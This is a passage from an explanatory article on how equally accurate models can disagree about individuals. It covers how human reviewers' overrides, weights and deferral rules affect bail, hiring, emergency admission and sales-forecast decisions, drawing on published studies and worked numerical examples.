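2. It uses a quick method to grow a reasonably good tree for each group and adds the two totals.
3. If the sum exceeds the limit, it drops that first question. Otherwise it repeats the process within each group, using whatever part of the limit the other group leaves over.
4. If it finds a better tree for one group, it gives the other group more room and searches there again.

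Every tree that PRAXIS returns is within the limit, but it can miss a tree that qualifies if the quick method does much worse on some group than the best possible tree would. On each of the 22 data sets where Heile and colleagues could compare it with an exact list, PRAXIS found more than 98 per cent of the trees on average. It took 0.09 seconds on the records of 4,966 American defendants whom courts had assessed with COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, while two exact programs took 7 and 65 seconds. On customer records with 472 variables, PRAXIS took 35 seconds, compared with 34 hours for the one exact program that finished.

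### Equal accuracy, opposite answers

Models in a Rashomon set can be equally accurate and still disagree about individuals. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, give an example with 100 cases and two yes-or-no facts, where each of the four combinations of facts covers 25 cases. The outcome occurs when exactly one of the facts is true. No weighted sum with a cut-off can get all four groups right, but four different ones get three groups right, an error rate of 25 per cent. Each fails on a different group, so any two of them disagree on 50 cases. This is ideal for an ensemble, because only one of the four models is wrong about any given case and a majority vote therefore gets all 100 right.

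Models with similar accuracy can disagree about individual people. On COMPAS records, Marx and colleagues found two linear models that were each wrong about 33.4 per cent of new cases but gave one defendant opposite predictions. They then looked at all linear models whose error rate was within one percentage point of the best model's. Switching from the best model to one of these would have changed 17 per cent of the predictions, and 44 per cent of defendants would have received the opposite prediction from at least one of them.

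These are worst-case figures, because they come from a computer search for the models that disagreed most. Fitting 1,100 penalised logistic regressions instead gave lower figures of 7 and 10 per cent.

Prisons in Catalonia have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built 78 points scores that could plausibly replace it. The scores predicted, with similar accuracy, who would return to prison within five years. The researchers tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two scores picked at random gave a person the same prediction 91 per cent of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70 per cent of people, although their weights differed considerably. The scores may have agreed so often partly because the researchers allowed only weights that raise the risk for unfavourable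 facts. The scores made largely the same errors, so averaging them would remove few.

### Does disagreement show which cases a person should see?

Disagreement among several models should help identify the cases where a prediction is more likely to be wrong. If models split evenly on a yes-or-no question, half of them are wrong whatever the answer is. An organisation could let the models settle the cases they agree on and send the rest to a reviewer. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) describes an ensemble that gives no prediction when models trained on resampled data disagree too much, and argues that those cases will generally have a higher error rate.

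Some of the most direct tests use complex models. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) trained ensembles of language models to classify text and tabular data. Their system referred a case to an expert if the ensemble was close to undecided or if small changes to the input altered its members' predictions. Far fewer errors went unchecked than with a single model, and referrals rose moderately. But the researchers assumed that the expert is always right.

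Nguyen and colleagues used disagreement among small decision trees in the Rashomon set to choose which cases to label next, then retrained the trees. They report accuracy gains of up to 20 per cent over standard methods on five data sets. Before counting votes, they kept only one tree from each group that classified every case identically, because duplicates make agreement look stronger than it is. The result shows that disagreement can identify cases whose true outcomes would improve the models, but not that a reviewer, who has to decide before the outcome is known, would judge those cases well.

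When the models are points scores, seeing where they disagree may add little to what a single score shows. In the Catalan study, the scores disagreed mainly about people close to the cut-off. A reviewer with one score could find many of the same people by looking for totals just above or below it. There may also be some cases among these that nobody could predict much better than chance.

Models also disagree more often about some groups than others. In data on violent rearrest, Marx and colleagues found that near-best models gave conflicting predictions for 72.9 per cent of African-American defendants and 37.2 per cent of white ones. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) found that models estimating the risk of rearrest conflicted for 39 per cent of African-American, 49 per cent of white and 98 per cent of Hispanic people. A rule that sends disputed cases to a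 human reviewer could therefore do so far more often for one group than for another.

### Why agreement does not show that a case is safe

Singh and Castillo tested a rule that labels a person as likely to return to prison only if all 78 scores do. Of every 1,000 people in their test, about 290 returned. The published error rates imply that the rule flagged about 200 of those 290 and 197 of the 710 who did not return. A unanimous flag was informative, because about half of the people flagged returned, compared with 29 per cent of the whole group. But a reviewer who treated the flag as conclusive would have been wrong about the other half.

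Complex models also fail together. The 32 language models in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* were all wrong on the same 38 items in one task, 8 in another and 4 in the third. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been far below one. Some items may simply have been hard for every model.

A human reviewer may also miss the errors that models share. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) compared models that diagnose skin conditions from images with two dermatologists. The models failed together about as often as expected by chance on images that both dermatologists got right, but more often than chance on images that both got wrong. Looking at those images again would probably not have helped, but other information, such as a biopsy, might have. Similarly, when a decisive fact is missing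 from the records, every simple model lacks it, so a reviewer can't tell from their agreement that anything is missing.

### Keeping an ensemble readable

Three scores as short as the two-item bail score fit on one page, and a reviewer can see which item makes them differ, which is impossible with a forest of hundreds of decision trees.

Some ensembles reduce to a single model. Suppose one score gives 3 points for a missed court date and 1 for being under 30, and another gives 1 point for a missed date and 3 for a pending charge. Their average gives 2 points for a missed date, 0.5 for being under 30 and 1.5 for a pending charge. The reviewer then has only one score to read, but can no longer see where the original two disagreed. Models can be combined this way if they are weighted sums, but not if the ensemble uses votes, trees or averaged probabilities.

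Another approach uses one simple model for each subgroup. To form each group, Arwade and Olafsson (2025), in *Learning Ensembles of Interpretable Simple Structure*, start from a random record, add the records most similar to it, then add the records most similar to those, and continue until they find no new ones. They repeat this with the remaining records and fit a separate logistic regression to each group. A reviewer needs to read only the model for the group the case belongs to. The method assumes that the groups are clearly separate, and the researchers had to add workarounds for real data, where groups overlap. It also loses the benefits of averaging, since only one model applies to each case, and each model has fewer records from which to estimate its weights.

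Singh and Castillo apply 78 scores to each person and use only the lowest result, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Checking a result therefore requires reading just one score. In their test, this rule had a higher balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates for people who returned to prison and people who didn't) than averaging the scores or picking one at random. But part of its advantage may come from the training data, which left out people released in later years who had not returned, and so probably inflated all the scores. Compared with a typical single score built without the fairness search, the rule wrongly flagged fewer of those who stayed out of prison (28 per cent instead of 43 per cent) but missed more of those who returned (31 per cent instead of 17 per cent).

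When an ensemble is too large to read, an organisation can summarise what its models have in common. In *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025) draw a curve showing how a model's average prediction changes as one variable changes. They average the curves of all the near-best models and add a band showing how much the result depends on which models are included. They tested this on 35 data sets, using mostly complex models. In 15 of the 29 data sets with more than one near-best model, less than 70 per cent of the best model's curve lay inside the band, so an explanation based on that model alone would often have been misleading about what the data support. Because the curve describes the average case, a reviewer could not use it to work out why the ensemble gave a particular defendant a high score.

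## What can a human reviewer add that the models lack?

A human reviewer may know a decisive fact that is missing from the records and therefore unavailable to every model in the ensemble. In the standard example, from Meehl's 1954 book, a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, based on facts such as his age and academic subject. Then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would drop the prediction. Nothing was wrong with the formula, but too few people in the data had broken legs for it to take account of them.

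Reviewers can add information that the models lack, notice that conditions have changed since the organisation collected its data, and judge which kind of error is worse. The first two can make predictions more accurate, while the third affects only what the organisation does about a prediction.

### How far should an extra fact move a prediction?

At best, a human reviewer knows a few more facts about a case than the model does. Meehl quotes an argument by the psychologist Gordon Allport that seems to imply reviewers can add much more. Allport wrote that even if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent doesn't have an 80 per cent chance of doing so. In Allport's view, he is certain either to reoffend or to go straight, and someone who knew all the causes in his case could say which, but no reviewer knows all the causes.

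Suppose a model puts a defendant's risk of missing court at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4, and the judge sets bail when the risk is 40 per cent or more. The judge notices that the defendant seems evasive. If people who miss court seem evasive twice as often as people who don't, the odds double to 1 to 2. The risk is then 33 per cent, so the judge should still release the defendant without bail. Suppose instead the judge learns that the defendant has a one-way ticket abroad, and that such tickets are 20 times as common among people who miss court as among people who don't. The odds become 5 to 1, a risk of 83 per cent, and the judge should override the model.

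The calculation assumes that the extra fact is unrelated to those the model already uses. If evasive defendants are mostly young and the model already adds points for youth, the judge would partly count the same thing twice.

### Changed conditions

A reviewer may also know about a change in conditions that can affect all of a model's predictions, not just one. If a court starts sending text reminders, a score fitted to older records will overstate everyone's risk of missing a court date. Someone who works there may realize this long before it shows up in the data. It is usually better to correct the model than to have reviewers adjust for the change case by case, because they will probably do so unevenly.

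People also believe things have changed when they haven't. Fildes and Goodwin (2007, *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*) studied four companies in Britain whose staff adjust statistical demand forecasts. Forecasters at one company never used sales data more than three years old because "the trends were different." Fildes and Goodwin found no evidence that anyone had tested this. Some forecasts used only the last six months of data, which left the statistical method little chance of finding a pattern. The staff could have tested their claim by checking whether adding the older data made forecasts of recent sales worse.

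### Which error is worse?

Let p be the predicted risk, M the cost of missing a serious case and F the cost of a false alarm. Failing to act has an expected cost of pM, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Acting is the better choice when

p > F / (F + M)

If sending home a patient with a dangerous bleed is 20 times as bad as admitting a patient needlessly, a hospital should admit anyone whose risk is above 1/21, or about 5 per cent. If it is only five times as bad, the cut-off rises to about 17 per cent, even though the patient's predicted risk is the same. An organisation can make most of these judgements in advance by choosing one cut-off for all cases.

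A prediction is hard to interpret when a reviewer has built a value judgement into it. At one of the four companies, a retailer, forecasters' upward adjustments raised the average error from 32 to 65 per cent of actual sales. Fildes and Goodwin found that the forecasters were often estimating how much stock would prevent empty shelves. They might raise a forecast of 500 units to 550 for this reason and still call it a forecast, so a colleague could easily take 550 as the most likely level of sales.

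A recommendation may also change how a reviewer weighs the two errors. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, possibly because a judge who released someone on a tool's advice is easier to defend if the defendant then commits a crime.

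### A test for knowledge that the models lack

*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) presents a test of whether experts know something useful that a model doesn't. The test uses past cases and doesn't require anyone to say what the extra knowledge is.

1. Choose a type of model that the organisation could realistically use, such as all small decision trees.
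2. Sort past cases into groups within which no model of that type can tell who will have the outcome.
3. Within each group, check whether the expert's judgement still predicts the outcome. If it does, the expert has added something that no model of that type could.

More exactly, let X be the recorded facts, Y the outcome and F the type of model. A group S is indistinguishable, up to a small tolerance α, if every model f in F satisfies

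|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

Covariance (Cov) is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and zero when they have no linear relationship. The test then measures the covariance between the expert's judgement and the outcome in the same group.

Suppose that 100 patients look alike to every model and that 30 of them turn out to need urgent treatment. The best a model can do is give each patient a risk of 30 per cent, which has a mean squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A doctor admits 50 of the patients, including 25 of the 30. The covariance between admission and need is the share of patients who were both admitted and in need, minus the share expected by chance, or 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.10. Anyone who knows the doctor's decisions can give the admitted patients a risk of 50 per cent and the others 10 per cent, which cuts the error to 0.17. A doctor who admitted 50 patients at random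 would include 15 of the 30 on average, so the covariance would be zero and knowing the decisions would not reduce the error.

Alur and colleagues prove that the expert's judgement can lower the mean squared error in a group by at least four times the squared covariance, minus 2α. In the example, four times the squared covariance is 4 × 0.10² = 0.04, which equals the drop in error from 0.21 to 0.17.

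### The test in emergency rooms

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. An emergency doctor had to decide whether to admit each patient. Doctors can use the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a simple model that adds up points for nine facts, such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin, to give a total from 0 to 23. The researchers counted a case as serious if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to be readmitted within 30 days. About 42 per cent of cases were serious.

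| Who gets admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Serious cases admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the doctors chose | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Most cut-offs beat the doctors on the share of correct decisions, but using the most accurate one would mean sending home 27 per cent of the serious cases. The doctors evidently cared much more about avoiding missed serious cases than about avoiding needless admissions. They caught 99 per cent of serious cases and did slightly better than the one cut-off that also caught 99 per cent.

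To find out whether the doctors had information that the score left out, the researchers first compared patients who were identical on all nine facts. The 2,893 patients used for this fell into 669 groups, most too small to test. The researchers then grouped patients by total score. The doctors' decisions still predicted the outcome at most scores, but a better model of the same nine facts might have done so too.

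As a compromise, the final analysis used all decision trees up to three questions deep, which could draw on the nine facts and the score. It sorted the patients into seven groups that such trees could barely divide further. Among 724 patients set aside, the doctors' decisions still carried information about the outcome, most clearly in one middle group.

Adding the doctors' decisions to the predictions lowered the overall mean squared error only slightly, from 0.1442 to 0.1362, and the improvement was not statistically significant. The doctors' knowledge was more useful in some groups than in others. Consulting them only about the middle group would have left 86 per cent of cases to be decided automatically and cut needless admissions from 77 to 54 per cent of the patients without a serious problem. But it would have caught only 97.4 per cent of serious cases, below the guidelines' minimum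 of 99 per cent.

The test can't show that the doctors' extra knowledge is impossible to record. They may have noticed something that a tenth item on the score could capture, or combined the nine facts in a way that a bigger tree could capture. Admission may also have affected the outcome, since admitted patients are more likely to have a procedure. Specialists usually made the later decision about the procedure, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. The method also assumes that conditions stay the same, so it can't measure an expert's ability to notice when conditions change.

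An expert can add useful information to a model's predictions even when the expert is less accurate than the model overall. In *Algorithm, Human, or the Centaur*, Dean, Orfanoudaki and colleagues studied 1,537 transplants and tried to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Their complex model beat the medical experts, but a version that also used the experts' predictions beat both. By their analysis, experts add little if their predictions closely follow the model's or have almost no relation to the outcome.

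### What happens when people override

In both medical studies, a statistical procedure set the weight given to the expert's judgement, whereas a reviewer who overrides a model has to choose that weight alone. The studies of overrides below come from bail courts, hiring and sales forecasting, and none gave people several models of the same outcome.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The judges saw two points-based scores, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain.

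A strict judge will see little misconduct among the people she releases, even if she is bad at telling who is risky. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the score at the same release rate. Say a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or are arrested again. The researchers compare this group with the 80 defendants who have the lowest scores. If only 14 of those would have missed court or been arrested again, the judge's choice of whom to release led to two extra cases. The judge may have jailed some of the 80 low scorers, so their outcomes are missing, the same problem Jung and colleagues faced. Because the court assigned judges roughly at random, the researchers could estimate those outcomes from judges who released nearly everyone with similar scores.

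An estimated 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the score and 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. Overall, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. The result was similar when misconduct included only missed court dates or only new arrests, so it probably doesn't come from judges caring more about one than the other.

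*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain defendants, but misconduct rates barely changed. Judges may therefore follow or override a recommendation partly because of how the decision will look.

Managers who hire staff show a similar pattern. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2017) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs. A proprietary algorithm, which managers presumably couldn't work through by hand, rated applicants green, yellow or red. The firms cared a lot about how long people stayed, because the median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training. With the test, new hires stayed about 25 per cent longer.

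The managers could still hire whomever they liked. Hoffman and colleagues counted one exception for every pair of applicants in which a manager hired the lower-rated one and not the higher-rated one, then divided the total by the largest number possible. Suppose three greens and two lower-rated yellows apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. That makes two exceptions, because the manager hired a yellow over the two remaining greens. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so the exception rate is 2/6, or 33 per cent. The average rate was 22 per cent. Managers whose rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed in the job for 6 to 7 per cent less time.

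The researchers couldn't see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where greens turned the job down. But the result held when they looked only at cases with at least as many greens as jobs. Some applicants who were passed over got a job at the same place in a later month. Among them, greens and yellows who had first been passed over for a red stayed 12 to 14 per cent longer than the red did. In the firms that recorded output per hour, managers who made more exceptions didn't hire more productive workers. These jobs involved one simple task, so a manager's impression of an applicant might be worth more in other jobs.

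On average, sales forecasters did better than the judges and managers. The four companies usually started with a simple method that projects a product's past sales forward, according to *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006). Staff then adjusted the result for events such as promotions. Across more than 60,000 forecasts, Fildes and Goodwin found that these adjustments lowered the average error by 3.6 percentage points at the three companies other than the retailer.

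Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones made little difference or did slight harm. A small change can't affect accuracy much, but Fildes and Goodwin also point out that a large one takes courage, because managers will notice if it goes wrong. Forecasters therefore tend to make large changes only when they have good information, so the pattern is not a reason to make every adjustment bigger.

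Downward adjustments helped far more than upward ones. More than a third of the upward adjustments went in the wrong direction, as when a forecaster raises a forecast from 600 to 650 and sales turn out to be 580. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) attribute this to a general bias towards optimism. If the three companies had allowed only downward adjustments, staff would have lowered the average error by more than 20 points. The direction of the bias probably depends on the job, since sales staff hope for high sales, while a judge may fear bad press if a released defendant kills someone.

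### Can anyone spot a good override in advance?

The number of overrides is a poor guide to how well a judge uses them. The better and worse bail judges overrode the score about equally often, at similar risk levels and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups of judges also had similar years of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

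The better and worse judges differed in how they used information that the score left out. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the facts the score used, then compared each group with its model. The better judges did better than their model, so the other information they considered must have helped. The worse judges did worse than theirs, which suggests that the other information they considered mostly added noise. Most of this extra information was available on paper. The judges usually decided before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, using a report that listed details such as the defendant's housing and signs of mental illness.

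The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing that a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and money.

These findings suggest four questions to ask before the outcome is known: can the reviewer name a fact that the model doesn't use, is it about this case, can someone else check it, and do past cases show that it matters? A broken leg passes all four, but another defendant's crime fails because it isn't about this case. A promotion also passes, but the forecaster still has to estimate how much it will raise sales, and optimism can inflate that estimate. No study here tested such a checklist, and a reviewer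 can satisfy it and still be wrong.

Reviewers also find it easy to think of reasons. Fildes and Goodwin describe forecasters who could explain every swing in a sales graph, including the random ones, and so became too sure that their adjustments would help. Writing down the reason for each adjustment at least lets the organisation check later which kinds were any good. In a survey, 69 per cent of companies claimed to keep such records, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively.

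A reviewer's past overrides would be more convincing evidence, but they take a long time to accumulate. A reviewer who is right in 60 per cent of yes-or-no overrides improves on the model, yet after 25 overrides there is still a 15 per cent chance that most of them were wrong. A reviewer who is right only 40 per cent of the time has the same chance of looking better than the model. Even with nearly 38,000 cases, Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of judges beat the score but couldn't reliably identify those judges. Overrides that put a defendant in jail can't be checked, because nobody sees what the defendant would have done if released.

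## How should the human judgement and the model outputs be combined?

An organisation can decide how much influence its reviewers have even if it can't tell good overrides from bad ones in advance. The bail judges and hiring managers saw a recommendation and were largely free to ignore it, which is one of four common ways to combine human judgement with an ensemble. These methods can lead to different decisions in the same case.

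Suppose an ensemble estimates a defendant's risk of missing court at 30 per cent, the judge estimates it at 60 per cent, and the court sets bail when the risk is 40 per cent or more.

1. The models advise and the person decides. The judge reads the ensemble's output along with the file, forms a view and rules. She has the last word, so if she still thinks the risk is 60 per cent, she sets bail.
2. The person's rating enters a formula that decides. The judge rates something the models can't see, such as how unstable the defendant's life seems, on a scale from 1 to 5. A formula adds her rating to the other variables and has the last word. If each step above 3 adds five percentage points and she gives a 4, the risk comes to 35 per cent and the court releases the defendant.
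3. Both judge independently and the court averages the results. The judge writes down a probability before she sees any output, and a rule fixed in advance combines it with the ensemble's. Neither party has the last word. A plain average gives 45 per cent, which means bail. If the judge gets a quarter of the weight, the result is 37.5 per cent, which means release.
4. The models settle the clear cases and defer the rest. The court chooses two limits, say 15 and 50 per cent. The ensemble has the last word on cases outside them, and the judge has the last word on cases in between, including this one.

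When a formula or a pair of limits settles a case, the official who chose the numbers has already made part of the decision. A defendant who wants to know who is responsible may have to identify that official as well as the judge.

### Who should combine the facts?

There is strong evidence for using a formula to combine the information. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled studies of hiring and university admissions. It compared formulas with overall human judgement in using information about applicants to predict their later success, such as promotion, supervisors' ratings or grades. Predictions were consistently less accurate when people combined the information, even when they were experts who knew the job and the organisation. For job performance, the formulas predicted more than 50 per cent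 better, according to the abstract as reprinted by Decision Science News.

A formula can include human judgement as an input, such as an interviewer's rating or, in Dawes's example, doctors' coding of biopsies. But it can use only the ratings that somebody planned for. A form with scores from 1 to 5 has no place to record an unexpected fact such as a broken leg, so the organisation needs a way to make exceptions, each of which overrides the formula.

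A reviewer who starts from a model's output may also do better than one who combines the raw facts without a model. *Man vs. Model?* (1990), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, found that forecasters who adjusted the output of macroeconomic models, which are usually too large to work through by hand, improved the forecasts more often than not, with some significant exceptions. But they tended to adjust too much, which suggests that an organisation might gain by keeping only part of each adjustment.

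### How much weight should the person get?

Averaging keeps a fixed share of the person's adjustment. If w is the person's weight, then

combined prediction = model + w × (person − model)

The best weight depends on how large each party's errors are and how far they overlap. Assume that neither party is biased. Let m be the standard deviation of the model's errors, h that of the human's errors, and r the error correlation between them. The combined prediction has an error variance of

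w²h² + (1 − w)²m² + 2w(1 − w)rmh

and the weight that makes this smallest is

w = (m² − rmh) / (m² + h² − 2rmh)

Suppose the model's errors have a standard deviation of m = 1, the person's have a standard deviation of h = 1.5, and the correlation between them is r = 0.3. The best weight on the person's judgement is then (1 − 0.45) / (1 + 2.25 − 0.9), or 0.23. This weight reduces the error variance from 1 for the model alone to 0.87, whereas a plain average raises it to 1.04. Any weight between 0 and about 0.47, twice the best weight, beats the model alone, so the organisation doesn't need to estimate the best weight precisely.

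The best weight on the person's judgement is positive only if r is below m/h, which is 0.67 in this example. At or above that point, the person's errors include all of the model's errors plus some of their own, so giving the person any positive weight makes the result worse. Below it, even a much less accurate person can improve on the model, as the transplant experts did.

As with two models, equal weights are best when the model and the human are equally accurate. Managers may sometimes be nearly as accurate as a model. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (1990), Blattberg and Hoch combined simple database models with managers' intuition in five business forecasting situations. The combination always beat both the model and the manager. On average, its R² (the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for) was 0.09 higher than that of the better single input.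 This was a 16 per cent improvement, which implies a rise from roughly 0.56 to 0.65. Blattberg and Hoch also assessed a rule of thumb of 50 per cent model and 50 per cent manager.

Their result is compatible with that of Kuncel and colleagues, since both favour a formula for the final step. The managers probably also knew things that the databases didn't contain. When a person and a model have the same information, their errors are likely to overlap more, and the best weight for the person's judgement will be lower.

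The better the model, the less a person can add. Suppose the earlier ensemble of three models, whose average has an error variance of 0.73, replaces the single model. The person is the same as before, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3 with those of each model. The person's best weight drops from 0.23 to 0.14, and adding the person lowers the variance by only 5 per cent. An organisation therefore can't expect to get the full benefit of both several models and a reviewer.

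### What if the person has already seen the output?

The calculation changes if the person sees the model's answer first and moves towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. If the person in the first example moves halfway, her stated prediction is the average of her own view and the model's answer. Giving that prediction a weight of 0.23 then gives her own view a weight of only 0.12. The error variance is 0.90, and the gain shrinks from about 13 per cent to about 10.

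If the organisation knew that the reviewer always moved halfway to the model's answer, it could double her weight to 0.47 and recover the full gain. A plain average, which gave her too much weight when she judged independently, would now be almost ideal. But people move by different amounts in different cases, and if someone adopts the model's answer outright, no weighting can recover their own judgement. Anchoring also makes the reviewer look more accurate. The standard deviation of her errors falls from 1.5 to 1.02, nearly the same as the model's, while the correlation between her errors and the model's rises from 0.3 to 0.71. If reviewers make an independent judgement first, the organisation doesn't have to guess how far they moved. Otherwise, it has to estimate the weight from predictions that people made under the procedure it actually uses.

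### Combining two probabilities

Averaging can also be too cautious. Suppose that 20 per cent of defendants miss court, and that the model and the judge each put one defendant's risk at 40 per cent. The average is 40 per cent. But if they reached that figure from unrelated evidence, each has a separate reason to think the defendant riskier than usual. Bayes' rule then gives

combined odds = (model's odds × judge's odds) / odds for defendants in general

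or (2/3 × 2/3) / (1/4) = 16/9, a risk of 64 per cent. If both relied on the same age and court record, the judge has added nothing and the risk is still 40 per cent.

Bayesian combination deals with this by estimating the overlap from past cases in which both parties gave an answer and a level of confidence. It can also correct for an overconfident person by learning, for example, that her "90 per cent" usually means 70. The drawback is that these methods often rest on strong assumptions, such as scores that follow a bell curve, according to Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*

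Without records of how the human's and the model's predictions relate, no way of combining them is safe. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) study fixed rules that turn the parties' probabilities into a yes-or-no prediction. They assume each party is calibrated, meaning that the outcome occurs in 60 per cent of the cases it puts at 60 per cent. They prove that unless a rule practically always follows the same party, it can do worse than the least accurate party.

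A made-up court with 100 defendants illustrates the problem.

| Defendants | Model's risk | Judge's risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 60% | 20% | Miss court |
| 15 | 20% | 60% | Miss court |
| 10 | 60% | 60% | Attend |
| 60 | 20% | 20% | Attend |

Both parties are calibrated. For instance, the model gives 25 people a risk of 60 per cent, and 15 of them miss court. If a risk above 50 per cent counts as a prediction that the person will miss court, each party is right about 75 defendants. Averaging gives 40 per cent for each of the 30 people they disagree about, so it predicts that all 30 will attend and is right about only 60 defendants overall. Following whichever party is further from 50 per cent gives the same result. But someone with records of both parties' estimates and the outcomes could see that people miss court exactly when the two disagree, and could get all 100 right.

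The case is contrived. The theorem concerns what a rule can guarantee, which may differ from what usually happens, and it applies only to the number of correct yes-or-no predictions. In the same court, averaging lowers the mean squared error of the probabilities from 0.18 to 0.17.

Peng and colleagues allow one exception, which is that a calibrated party who is completely certain can safely overrule the other. One safe arrangement is therefore to leave the model in charge and let the reviewer override it only for obvious errors. A broken leg comes close to giving the reviewer that certainty. Being 95 per cent sure doesn't guarantee that an override is safe, because the reviewer may be wrong mainly in the cases where she and the model disagree.

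### When is synergy possible?

Campagner and colleagues state the conditions for synergy in terms of disagreements between the person and the model. Assuming the final decision follows them when they agree, synergy occurs if and only if the person is right in more than half of the disagreements where the final decision sides with the person, and the model is right in more than half of those where it sides with the model. The first condition is the familiar test for overrides.

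They checked this against seven studies of clinicians who made a diagnosis, saw a real or simulated AI system's answer and then made a final decision. None of the AI systems was a points score. Synergy occurred in three studies. In the other four, the AI system was more accurate than the clinicians, whose overrides did more harm than good. In the study of knee scans, for example, overrides corrected 202 errors and introduced 238.

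In the four studies that Campagner and colleagues report, clinicians lost accuracy mainly by keeping their own wrong answers. Those who were wrong at first kept their answer against correct advice 59 to 84 per cent of the time, and those who were right at first kept theirs against wrong advice 85 to 91 per cent of the time. Campagner and colleagues suggest a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI system discourages people from correcting it, but their counts fit that explanation less well.

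In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) make the stronger claim that synergy is impossible once the error correlation passes a threshold. This resembles the condition that r must be below m/h. But their simple formula for the threshold holds only for parties barely better than guessing, and they contradict themselves about more accurate ones. They put the threshold at 0.8 for parties right 80 per cent of the time, then say that nearly perfect parties need a correlation close to zero. An organisation shouldn't use the formula to rule synergy in or out.

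Synergy is also an incomplete goal. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that it can be measured only once the true answers are known, and that it leaves out fairness and how much of the reviewer's time is used. A court that gains half a percentage point in accuracy by having a judge study every file may prefer to have the judge spend that time on fewer cases.

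### Sending the hard cases to a person

Deferral saves reviewers' time because they see only some of the cases. Its effect on accuracy is easy to work out:

gain = share of cases deferred × (person's accuracy on them − models' accuracy on them)

It isn't enough for the models to do badly on the deferred cases. The person has to do better on those same cases.

The simplest rule defers a case whenever the models' confidence falls below a limit. Learned deferral also takes account of when the person tends to be right:

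1. Collect past cases that include the models' prediction, the person's own judgement and the true outcome.
2. Fit one small regression that predicts when the models are right and another that predicts when the person is right.
3. Send a new case to the person if her predicted chance of being right is higher by enough to justify her time.

Learning a deferral rule uses the joint records that Peng and colleagues show to be necessary. Some versions also train the predictive model together with the rule, so that training focuses on the cases where people do badly. Finding the best arrangement is computationally infeasible in general, according to research that Campagner and colleagues cite, so practical versions approximate it. The records can also go out of date. Once deferral starts, the reviewer no longer judges the clear cases, and the organisation can't tell whether she would now do better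 on them unless it sends her a random sample of them.

When a model defers some cases to a person, a less accurate model can be more useful if its confidence scores show which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Suppose that a person is right 70 per cent of the time on any case. One model gets 70 of 100 cases right, made up of 54 of the 60 on which its confidence is high and 16 of the other 40. If the person decides those 40 instead and gets 28 right, the total rises to 82. A second model gets 75 right but reports 75 per cent confidence on every case. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose which cases to defer, so the total stays at 75.

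*Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) works out the general conditions for such reversals. It also reports an online experiment in which 110 people, with advice from an AI assistant, judged which colour of dot was most common in a noisy animation. People made better decisions when the assistant's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly.

### Google DeepMind's test on fact-checking

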